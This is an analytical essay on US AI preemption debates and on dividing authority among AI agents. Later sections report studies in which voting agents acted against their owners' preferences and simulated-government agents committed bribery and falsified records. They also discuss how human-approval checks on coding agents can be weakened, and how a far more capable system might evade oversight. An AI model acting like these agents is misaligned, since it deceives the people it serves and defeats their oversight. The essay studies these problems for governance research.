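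| State rule | With a federal ceiling | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 24 hours | The 72-hour rule replaces it | The state rule stands |
| Report incidents within 15 days | The 72-hour rule replaces it | The 72-hour rule replaces it |
| No reporting rule | The 72-hour rule applies | The 72-hour rule applies |
| Employers must tell applicants when AI screens them | The state rule stands, because it concerns use | The state rule stands |

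A floor is harder to apply when the state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours, but only if someone has died. Its deadline is stricter than the federal one, but it covers fewer incidents. If the Commerce Department decides which rule applies, a president who dislikes state regulation could use the department's interpretations to turn the floor into a ceiling. The statute could prevent this by requiring laws to be compared one duty at a time and leaving each state duty in force until a court finds it weaker than the federal one.

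The states would also keep a role in enforcement under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced. A state attorney general who opts in would receive incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, though it could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision. An administration that wanted to protect a developer might therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Requiring a judge to hear from the state before approving any settlement would make that harder.

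### The argument for one national standard

A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily build a separate version for each state. If a large state sets strict requirements for training, companies may follow them nationwide, and that state's legislators will have made policy for people who cannot vote for them. In economic theory, as Fu and Phillips-Robins describe it, each subject belongs to the most local government that can manage it and bears the full effects of its decisions. For training frontier models, that is probably the federal government, which also has national security expertise that most states lack.

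Some duties may also conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the December panel an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages and also restrict the personal data they can use to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently. He argued that inconsistent requirements could cost smaller businesses most and lead some services to withdraw from certain states.

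The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but this count is less informative because a state can regulate deepfakes or hiring without adding to a model developer's duties. Its estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is even weaker evidence. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

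The national case therefore supports federal rules for training and testing the most capable models, but gives much less support to a ban on state laws about how landlords, police or employers use AI.

### The argument for state authority

The FRONTIER Act's main duties resemble those in the state laws it would displace. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, welcomed the bill partly because it builds on those laws. Congress would have had fewer examples to copy if it had barred state laws in 2025.

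State authority also protects against mistakes or neglect at the federal level. A president can dismiss the officials who would enforce a federal AI law, but not a state attorney general. This protection matters more because federal officials have been slow to carry out even the president's own order. If they were as slow to enforce the FRONTIER Act, a ceiling would leave nobody else with rules of their own to enforce.

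The bill could also leave a gap at the start. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules, and the largest developers would not need an outside assessor until a year after the department licensed one able to do the work. The institute wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would be a good condition for either a ceiling or a floor.

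Opposition to a freeze on state laws comes from both parties. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the earlier draft. Fiefia, who signed it, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Congress does not need to set a ceiling to address Schruers's worry about contradictory duties. Butler pointed out that courts already resolve direct conflicts between state and federal requirements, and that Congress could match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. The harder problem is an expensive rule that one state imposes on the whole country. Congress could override such a rule after it appeared instead of banning all such rules beforehand, but Congress acts slowly, and companies would have to comply in the meantime.

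### When Congress has preempted state law before

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempted state law on earlier technologies, from aviation and nuclear power to genetically modified food, it usually did so for one of three reasons: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the rest, or to use federal expertise. It seldom preempted state law across a whole field, and it typically replaced the state rules it displaced with federal ones. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private actors there.

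Major preemption laws usually had support from both parties. They tended to pass after state laws had started to conflict but before those laws were well established, when companies feared many sets of rules more than a single federal one.

In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that AI did not yet need general preemption. Most state laws dealt with particular uses, and no state was about to set policy for the country. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest in model development.

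The 2025 moratorium departed from this pattern because it would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. The FRONTIER Act fits the pattern much better because it has sponsors from both parties, contains substantive federal duties and covers only part of the field. Conditions are also more favourable now that California, New York and Illinois all have frontier safety laws. But the history shows only what Congress tends to do, and Fu and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that Congress has not always chosen well.

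### The risk of arbitrary executive power

A federal safety law could also give the president more power over AI companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government able to shut down dangerous models could also shut down models whose output it dislikes. It cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that officials would abuse that power. MacCleery, who wants much stronger regulation than Cato, also objected when the administration declared an AI company a supply chain risk after the company insisted on constitutional limits.

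Cato would allow the government to shut down a model only under these conditions:

1. The law sets a clear and largely objective threshold, such as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
2. It names the one agency that can act.
3. It states what the agency must prove, and puts the burden of proof on the government.
4. The agency makes its case to a judge, with a faster procedure in emergencies.

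The FRONTIER Act as introduced meets some of these conditions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

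The bill's threshold uses figures similar to Cato's, but it is less objective than it looks because the Secretary has to predict deaths before an accident happens. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a model poses a risk of 50 deaths.

The bill also differs from Cato's proposal in that a judge would review the order only after it took effect. A provisional order could keep a company's main product offline for 45 days on an official's preliminary view alone, but waiting for a judge could be too slow in an emergency. As with the 14-day halt suggested earlier, the order could take effect immediately and lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

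Cato's limits are designed to stop a government from doing too much, but an administration could also protect a friendly company by doing nothing. Under the bill, an outside assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider issuing an order. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress written reasons for refusing would expose such favouritism without forcing the Secretary to act.

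Cato also wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, preferably all of them. That fits badly with its distrust of the executive, because state governments are among the few bodies that can regulate AI without the president's cooperation. Cato would accept preemption limited to AI development as an improvement on current law, and this narrower version would leave states more of that independent power.

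### Who can act and who can block

The table shows what each actor can do from January 2027.

| Actor | Can do alone | Can block |
|---|---|---|
| President | Direct federal agencies, have the Justice Department sue states, dismiss FTC commissioners | Bills, by veto |
| Majority in either house | Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Any bill |
| 41 senators | Nothing | Most bills, by refusing to end debate |
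| FTC | Enforce consumer law and publish its view of state laws | Nothing in state law without a court |
| State legislature and governor | Pass a state AI law | Nothing in Congress |
| State attorney general | Enforce state law and sue federal agencies | Nothing without a court |
| Federal courts | Nothing until someone sues | State laws and federal orders that break higher law |
| Developer | Release a model, or leave a voluntary scheme | Nothing, though a lawsuit can delay a state law |

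A new federal statute normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60. To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member votes, about 31 House Republicans. In Tsebelis's terms, the president and a group of Senate Republicans are veto players.

While the two sides disagree, state laws remain in force. The National Law Review's post-election analysis predicts that laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the standard companies follow. It advises companies not to pause compliance work in the hope of federal preemption. But federal law still imposes no general duty to test a model or get permission before releasing it. The company in the hypothetical AI dispute could therefore release its model in most states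 unless it broke some other law, even if the public testing institute and most of Congress objected.

This default partly suits each side, so a compromise is less urgent. Democrats who favour state regulation keep the state laws, and the president avoids binding federal safety rules. A member of Congress who wants one strong national standard does not get it.

No actor has a monopoly on legitimacy under this arrangement, since the president cannot repeal a state law and Congress can rarely legislate without him. Its weakness is that nothing makes them settle a disagreement. Congress could start with a narrow statute that requires incident reports and leaves stricter state rules in place. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the companies can decline unless a committee issues a subpoena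 or Congress passes a law.

### The position in December 2026

| Status | Measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted law | Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois; Colorado's replacement law of May 2026 | They bind companies from the dates each law sets |
| Presidential orders | Executive Order 14365; the June order on voluntary model reviews | They instruct federal agencies but repeal no state law |
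| Proposals | The March framework, the FTC's policy statement, the FRONTIER Act and its floor version | None yet |
| Pledges | The White House Accord | The companies' own promises, which no court can enforce |

The Super Intelligence Force fits none of these rows well. The president chose its leader, but an appointment cannot give it any legal power that Congress has not granted over companies or states.

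The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On the December panel, Butler did not expect a president to sign a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

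## Dividing authority in systems of AI agents

Developers divide authority among the AI models in their products. For example, a coding agent may need a second model's approval before it can delete a file. Banks have long used a similar rule, called separation of duty, in which one employee prepares a large payment and another has to release it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) connects this rule to Madison's warning against concentrating powers in one department.

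The comparison with government is limited because the second model can stop the deletion but does not represent anyone. Voters give a senator the power to block a bill with a vote and can take that power back, whereas the reviewing model's power comes from a developer's settings. Suppose a welfare office uses one agent to stop benefits and another to check those decisions. The second agent may prevent many mistakes, but a claimant who loses her benefits still needs an official with the legal power to make that decision and a court that can overrule the official.

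### Measuring authority by outcome

Chen and colleagues start from a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords, rather than from the names of an agent's settings, which are a poor guide to who can do what. For each outcome, they find the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of people, AI models, or both that can bring it about but could not if any member were removed.

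They calculate three measures from these groups:

- **System Authority** is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all. If the list has *N* outcomes and the system can bring about *R* of them, System Authority is *R*/*N*.
- **Authority Separation** is the average number of participants who have to act together. If *m* is the size of the smallest group that can bring about an outcome, Authority Separation is the sum of *m* over the achievable outcomes, divided by *R*.
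- **Principal Authority** describes a single participant. If *d* is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the participant, Principal Authority is the sum of 1/*d* over all the listed outcomes, divided by *N*. An outcome adds nothing if no minimal coalition for it includes the participant.

Suppose a bank's list has only one outcome, paying compensation to a client. If the clerk has no access to the payment system, System Authority is 0. If the clerk can pay alone, System Authority and Authority Separation are both 1. If a colleague must release the clerk's payment, System Authority stays at 1, Authority Separation rises to 2, and each employee has a Principal Authority of 1/2.

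Chen and colleagues applied the measures to three coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, using a list of 599 outcomes. When Codex has to ask the user for approval, it can bring about 597 of the outcomes. It can bring about 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279, so Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467. With full access, Codex can bring about all 599 outcomes alone, and Authority Separation falls to 1.000.

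Full access adds only two outcomes to what the system can do, but the user gives up a veto over 279 outcomes. Codex's Principal Authority rises from 0.764, or (318 + 279/2)/599, to 1.000. A reviewer who checked only what the system can do would see almost no difference between the two settings.

### Another holder or another required participant

Adding an agent can either replicate authority or separate it. If a bank gives a second clerk access to the payment system, either clerk can pay alone, which Chen and colleagues call authority replication. Authority separation, unlike replication, adds a check because the bank requires a second employee to release each payment, so neither can pay alone.

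Codex can start helper agents, and each one has the same Principal Authority as the main agent. With ten helpers, eleven agents could each cause 318 outcomes on their own, but Authority Separation would still be 1.467. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a helper for exploring code. The helper's score of 0.896 equals the main agent's, so its modest role does not limit its authority. The same problem arises when two public bodies can each draw on the same budget without the other's approval.

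The table gives the results for seven configurations. The last column counts the outcomes that no group of AI models can bring about without a person.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Average participants | Outcomes that need a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 1.467 | 279 |
| Codex, AI reviewer approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0 |
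| Gemini CLI, Default mode | 552 | 1.857 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo mode | 552 | 1.013 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo mode with AI review | 552 | 1.993 | 7 |

Google's Gemini CLI has more separation in Yolo mode with AI review than in Default mode, even though the number of outcomes that need a human falls from 473 to 7. If a regulator required an average of at least 1.9 participants, a developer could comply with two AI models and almost no human involvement. A rule about human control should therefore refer to the last column. It should also name the outcomes that matter most, because Chen and colleagues weight all 599 equally.

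They also count every reviewer as a full participant, even if it is careless or its judgment closely follows that of the agent it reviews. A user who reads only one request in 20 and approves the rest can catch at most 5 percent of the harmful ones, but the average stays at 1.467. Two copies of one model count as two participants, even though they may make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite Anthropic's finding that people accept most permission prompts.

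A reviewer may also have powers of its own. The AI reviewer in Codex can cause 134 of the outcomes on its own, so it does more than approve or refuse requests. The measures would help a designer notice such powers and decide whether the reviewer needs them.

### Legislating agents, executing software and human judges

A coding agent usually has one owner, who can change its settings. When agents belong to different people and trade with one another, no owner can set rules for all of them. In *AgentCity* (April 2026), Ruan and Zhang proposed a constitution for such agents. They worry that the agents will plan the work, carry it out and judge the results, and that no outside person will be able to follow what happened.

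Their answer is to separate three functions. Agents legislate, software executes the rules they make, and humans adjudicate. The rules take the form of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. The agents would make a rule in these steps:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal for dividing up a piece of work.
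2. The agents see data on past performance and debate for up to three rounds.
3. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and at least 60 percent of agents have to vote. The proposal that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is adopted.
4. Software checks the winner against the constitution, including its limits on budgets.
5. A clerk agent turns the proposal into a smart contract, and software checks that the two match.

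Agents then bid for the work, and the software scores each bid on quality and price. Every agent has a human owner who puts down a deposit and can lose it if the agent misbehaves. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, punish their owners and amend the constitution.

The agents' legislature has much less power than its name suggests. People write the constitution and the voting procedure, and agents cannot change either. The agents decide budgets, deadlines and who does what, so their legislature is more like a committee that awards contracts. This limit is sensible because agents able to rewrite the standards for judging their work could excuse their own failures.

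Each agent has one vote, so an owner who registers ten agents would have ten votes. The deposits make extra votes expensive, but they also favour rich owners. People who are affected by the agents' work but own no agent have no vote, so the design can make agents accountable to their owners but not to the wider public.

The protection against bribery is also weaker than Ruan and Zhang suggest. They calculate that bribing enough members of the human panel would cost 67 to 80 percent of the value of the work, and call such bribery economically irrational. That cost would deter someone who could gain half of the value, but someone who could take all of it would still profit. They also assume that the clerk agents, which run the debates and write the contracts, are trustworthy. They admit that the design has no defence left if the panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

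Ruan and Zhang work for the NetX Foundation, a blockchain foundation, and their design depends on a blockchain. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper from the previous month, built the same separation into the NetX Enterprise Framework. Their employer's interest in blockchains is a reason to ask for independent evidence that a blockchain works better than an ordinary database with outside auditors, though it does not make the design wrong.

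Such evidence would have to come from experiments. Ruan and Zhang pre-registered theirs, committing to predictions before seeing the data. They planned to compare 200 agents under four arrangements, from no governance to the full design, with ten runs of each. They predicted that agents under the full design would complete more than 80 percent of their milestones, and agents without governance fewer than 40 percent. If the ungoverned agents completed more than 60 percent, Ruan and Zhang would conclude that governance was unnecessary.

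In the April version, they report that the experiments are still in progress and that they have run only a pilot with five agents, which showed that the set-up was feasible. Even good results would leave the human branch untested, because a program with fixed decision rules stands in for the human judges. The experiments could show whether agents work better under the rules being tested, but not whether real people could hold the agents to account.

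### Whether an agent's vote can carry its owner's mandate

An owner can authorise an agent to vote, limit its authority to certain questions and switch it off. That gives the agent a clearer mandate than many human advocates have. But the mandate is of little use if the agent does not vote as its owner would want.

A class at Stanford University tested this with thirty undergraduates. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which the instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes two experiments. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing the purpose. A week later, each explained their political views to an AI agent, which then voted on the same proposals.

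On average, the agents matched their owners' votes 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their owners had asked for the hardest questions the agent could think of, and the other had told his agent to argue with him. These methods look promising, but ten votes are a short test. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time would get a perfect score about one time in nine.

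Agents that are right 62 percent of the time could still produce the correct result in a large vote if their mistakes cancelled out. Suppose that 60 percent of 100,000 owners support a proposal, and that each agent has a 38 percent chance of voting against its owner's preference. About 52.4 percent of the agents will vote yes, so the proposal will still pass.

Now suppose the agents all run on a model that is biased towards voting no. Half of the supporters' agents wrongly vote no, but only a fifth of the opponents' agents wrongly vote yes. The agents still match their owners 62 percent of the time, but only 38 percent of them vote yes, and the proposal fails. A larger electorate would not fix this. Anyone who tests voting agents should therefore check the direction of their mistakes as well as the number.

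In the second experiment, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature with three contested proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could buy or sell votes, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against all of its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. Many agents bought votes that already favored their side.

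One agent served its owner better than a simple record of his opinions could have. It sold its vote on the issue he cared about least and used the tokens on the other two, which he said was what he would have wanted. The essay acknowledges that this may have been luck. But an agent that trades votes has to know how strongly its owner feels about each issue, and most of the students had never told their agents.

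The tokens were worth nothing outside the class, so the agents had no real stakes. The experiment also ran only once, on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do much better. The experiment still shows what can go wrong if owners cannot overrule their agents. For a vote to carry an owner's mandate, the owner should at least be able to see it and cancel it before it takes effect. Reviewing votes takes time, which removes some of the benefit of using an agent.

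In an earlier project by the same instructor, a group of agents shared a pool of tokens and wrote their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents spent nearly all their debates on procedure. AgentCity avoids this problem by not giving agents control over its procedural rules.

### Corruption in simulated governments

Dividing power among agents is supposed to make abuse harder. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) studied abuse of power in simulated governments where each agent played an institution, such as a treasury or a parliament. They used six AI models and three stylised regimes, which they called federal, communist and socialist. Another AI model checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses such as bribery and falsified records.

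A run counted as a governance failure if the judge found at least one sufficiently serious abuse. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Federal | Communist | Socialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% (44.4–97.5) | 40% (12.2–73.8) | 10% (0.3–44.5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% (42.8–94.5) | 87.5% (47.3–99.7) | 30% (6.7–65.2) |
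| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 90% (55.5–99.7) | 100% (69.2–100) | 70% (34.8–93.3) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% (55.5–99.7) | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) |

The intervals are wide because each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 of the 180 runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the federal template failed in eight of ten runs, the communist template in four of ten, and the socialist template in one of ten. If the federal and communist templates had the same true failure rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17 percent of the time. The gap between the federal and socialist templates is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one at least that large less than 1 percent of the time.

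Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed nearly every time. That exception is large, since failure rates under the socialist template ranged from 10 percent for Claude to 100 percent for three of the Qwen models, a wider range than any model showed across the three templates.

They also suggest that more capable models can overwhelm the effect of good institutions. Their own results do not fit this claim well, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than the small Qwen models and failed least often overall.

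The templates differed in several ways at once:

| Template | Agents | Executive | Oversight | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 28 | President, departments and independent agencies | Congress, an audit office and courts | Mixed market |
| Communist | 21 | General Secretary, Politburo and Central Committee | A coordinating assembly and courts | Central planning |
| Socialist | 23 | Elected prime minister, president and cabinet | Parliament, constitutional court and electoral commission | Mixed, with a planning commission |

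Any of these differences could have affected the results, and so could the length of the transcripts, because a single abuse makes a run fail. If each segment has a 1 percent chance of containing an abuse, a run with 50 segments fails about 39 percent of the time and a run with 100 segments about 63 percent. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge that run length influences their measure.

The results neither support nor refute the separation of powers in general, because no two templates differ only in whether power is divided. The federal template divides power among branches and did badly with Claude, but the socialist template also has a parliament and a constitutional court, and it did best. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru warn against reading the failure rates as claims about real regimes.

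The political labels probably do not explain the whole pattern. Abuses remained common when the researchers removed the labels, though they tried this only with GPT-5 mini. The judge was also reasonably accurate. In a sample of 200 segments, people agreed with 82 percent of the abuses it flagged, and it flagged 74 percent of the abuses people identified.

A better test would keep the agents, the economy and the transcript length the same and change one power. In the first version, the treasury could pay a supplier on its own authority. In the second, the audit office would have to agree. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 60 to 40 percent would take about 100 runs of each version. The researchers could first use Chen and colleagues' measures to confirm that the treasury in the second version could not pay without the audit office's agreement.

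### Administrative law as a guide to delegation

People could also give AI systems a role in governing other AI systems. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that administrative law can show when this is acceptable. Legislatures already delegate power to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue goals of their own. Courts review the agencies' decisions, often without the expertise to make those decisions themselves.

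Caputo draws five lessons from this experience:

1. Overseers can let an expert body do its work and still keep it to its purpose, though more of one usually means less of the other.
2. A delegation should have a specific purpose and clear limits, and some decisions should stay with people. Caputo suggests thresholds for critical risks and the use of autonomous weapons as possible examples.
3. Where overseers cannot judge a decision itself, they can require the decision-maker to give its true reasons and consider all the evidence.
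4. The public should be able to comment before a rule takes effect, and the decision-maker should have to respond.
5. Relying on someone else's greater expertise can be reasonable.

For example, an AI system might propose the capability threshold at which a model needs a full safety evaluation. The legislature would state the threshold's purpose, the system would analyse the evidence and publish its reasons, and a human regulator would accept or reject the proposal. The system could do most of the technical work without deciding how much risk the public should bear.

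This approach depends on the delegator having authority of its own, as Congress does when it lends power to an agency. A company that lets its model decide when the company's products need testing has no public authority to pass on, however good the procedure is.

The requirement to give reasons may also work less well for AI. Courts can order an agency to produce its internal records and question its officials, but an AI system's explanation may be plausible without describing what produced the decision. Caputo replies that researchers may eventually be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning more closely than anyone can inspect a person's. Until those methods are reliable, the regulator should test the proposal itself, for example by checking whether the threshold would have caught models that later proved dangerous.

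Many public bodies are also badly organised for this kind of oversight. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from German federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility usually approved a digital project when it started or changed and seldom followed it afterwards. Some officials had narrowed their projects in advance to avoid long disputes with these units.

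An agent that takes hundreds of actions a day across several departments does not fit that system well. Schmitz and colleagues suggest giving the departments that use the agent more of the oversight, with some central coordination. Staff there would know the work better than a distant compliance unit does, but they would be overseeing a tool that makes their own jobs easier. The study draws on accounts from six officials, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so it cannot show how common these problems are. The accounts still suggest that a legislature should check whether an agency can monitor an AI agent continuously before letting the agency delegate decisions to it.

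American administrative law is changing. Caputo cites several cases on agencies' powers, including a 1935 precedent that the Supreme Court has since overturned in *Trump v. Slaughter*. His lessons about reasons, limits and public comment still apply after that ruling, but a country that copied American law would now give independent overseers much less protection.

### When the overseen system is far more capable

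The opposite argument is that no such procedure can work if the AI system is much more capable than its overseers. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. He examines a hypothetical superintelligent system that substantially exceeds every human institution in most matters relevant to government. Its role would be limited to one field, people could suspend it, and its mandate would need regular renewal.

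His argument about accountability runs as follows:

1. Accountability rests on the three checks in Rost's rubric: information, justification and consequences.
2. In a central bank, these checks work fairly independently. Legislators may not follow the bank's models, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else.
3. Each check still depends on the legislators' ability to judge the bank's performance for themselves.
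4. If a system is far more capable than its overseers, they lose that ability, and all three checks weaken together.

If Rost is right, adding another committee would help little, because its members would understand no more than the first committee did. Adding a body that relies on the same bad data would help just as little.

The system's superior knowledge would not give it a right to rule either. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who argued that knowing more does not make an expert anyone's boss. People under such a system could therefore be subject to an authority that has no mandate and that they cannot effectively control.

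Part of this conclusion is almost true by definition, because Rost calls a capability gap "radical" once it is large enough to undermine the forms of oversight that work in existing institutions. How large the gap must be before oversight fails remains an open question, and the answer may differ between tasks. For example, an AI system could be far better than any person at finding weaknesses in software while ordinary staff can still check whether it stayed within the network it had permission to test.

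Overseers can also judge results without following the reasoning behind them. Rost accepts that a good track record can justify some authority, as it does for central banks and public health bodies. But he objects that a superintelligent system could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were sound. This objection is weaker when the result is simple and observable, such as whether a payment went out, than when people must judge whether a twenty-year economic policy was wise.

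Some checks need even less understanding. A person can refuse to approve an action that nobody has explained, and a permission can expire unless people renew it. These checks can work if the system cannot act without consent, which the last column of the table of coding agents measures. They would also block some good decisions, and a very capable system might persuade people to approve a bad one. Refusing approval would make no difference if the system could get around the restriction.

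Several AI systems could check one another, and people could decide what to do when the systems disagree. Rost analyses a single system and concedes that his conclusions might change if there were several systems with different goals. If one system reliably exposed another's mistakes, people would not have to understand every decision. But systems built in the same way might miss the same mistakes, and people would still need a way to tell which system was right when two disagreed.

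A regulator could look for the limits of its understanding by planting faults in each more capable AI system and checking how many its staff and its AI reviewers find. If the staff found 80 percent of the faults in one year's system and 30 percent in the next year's, the regulator would have a reason to narrow the newer system's permissions before renewing them. The test would cover only faults that somebody knew how to plant, so a good score could not rule out problems the testers don't understand.
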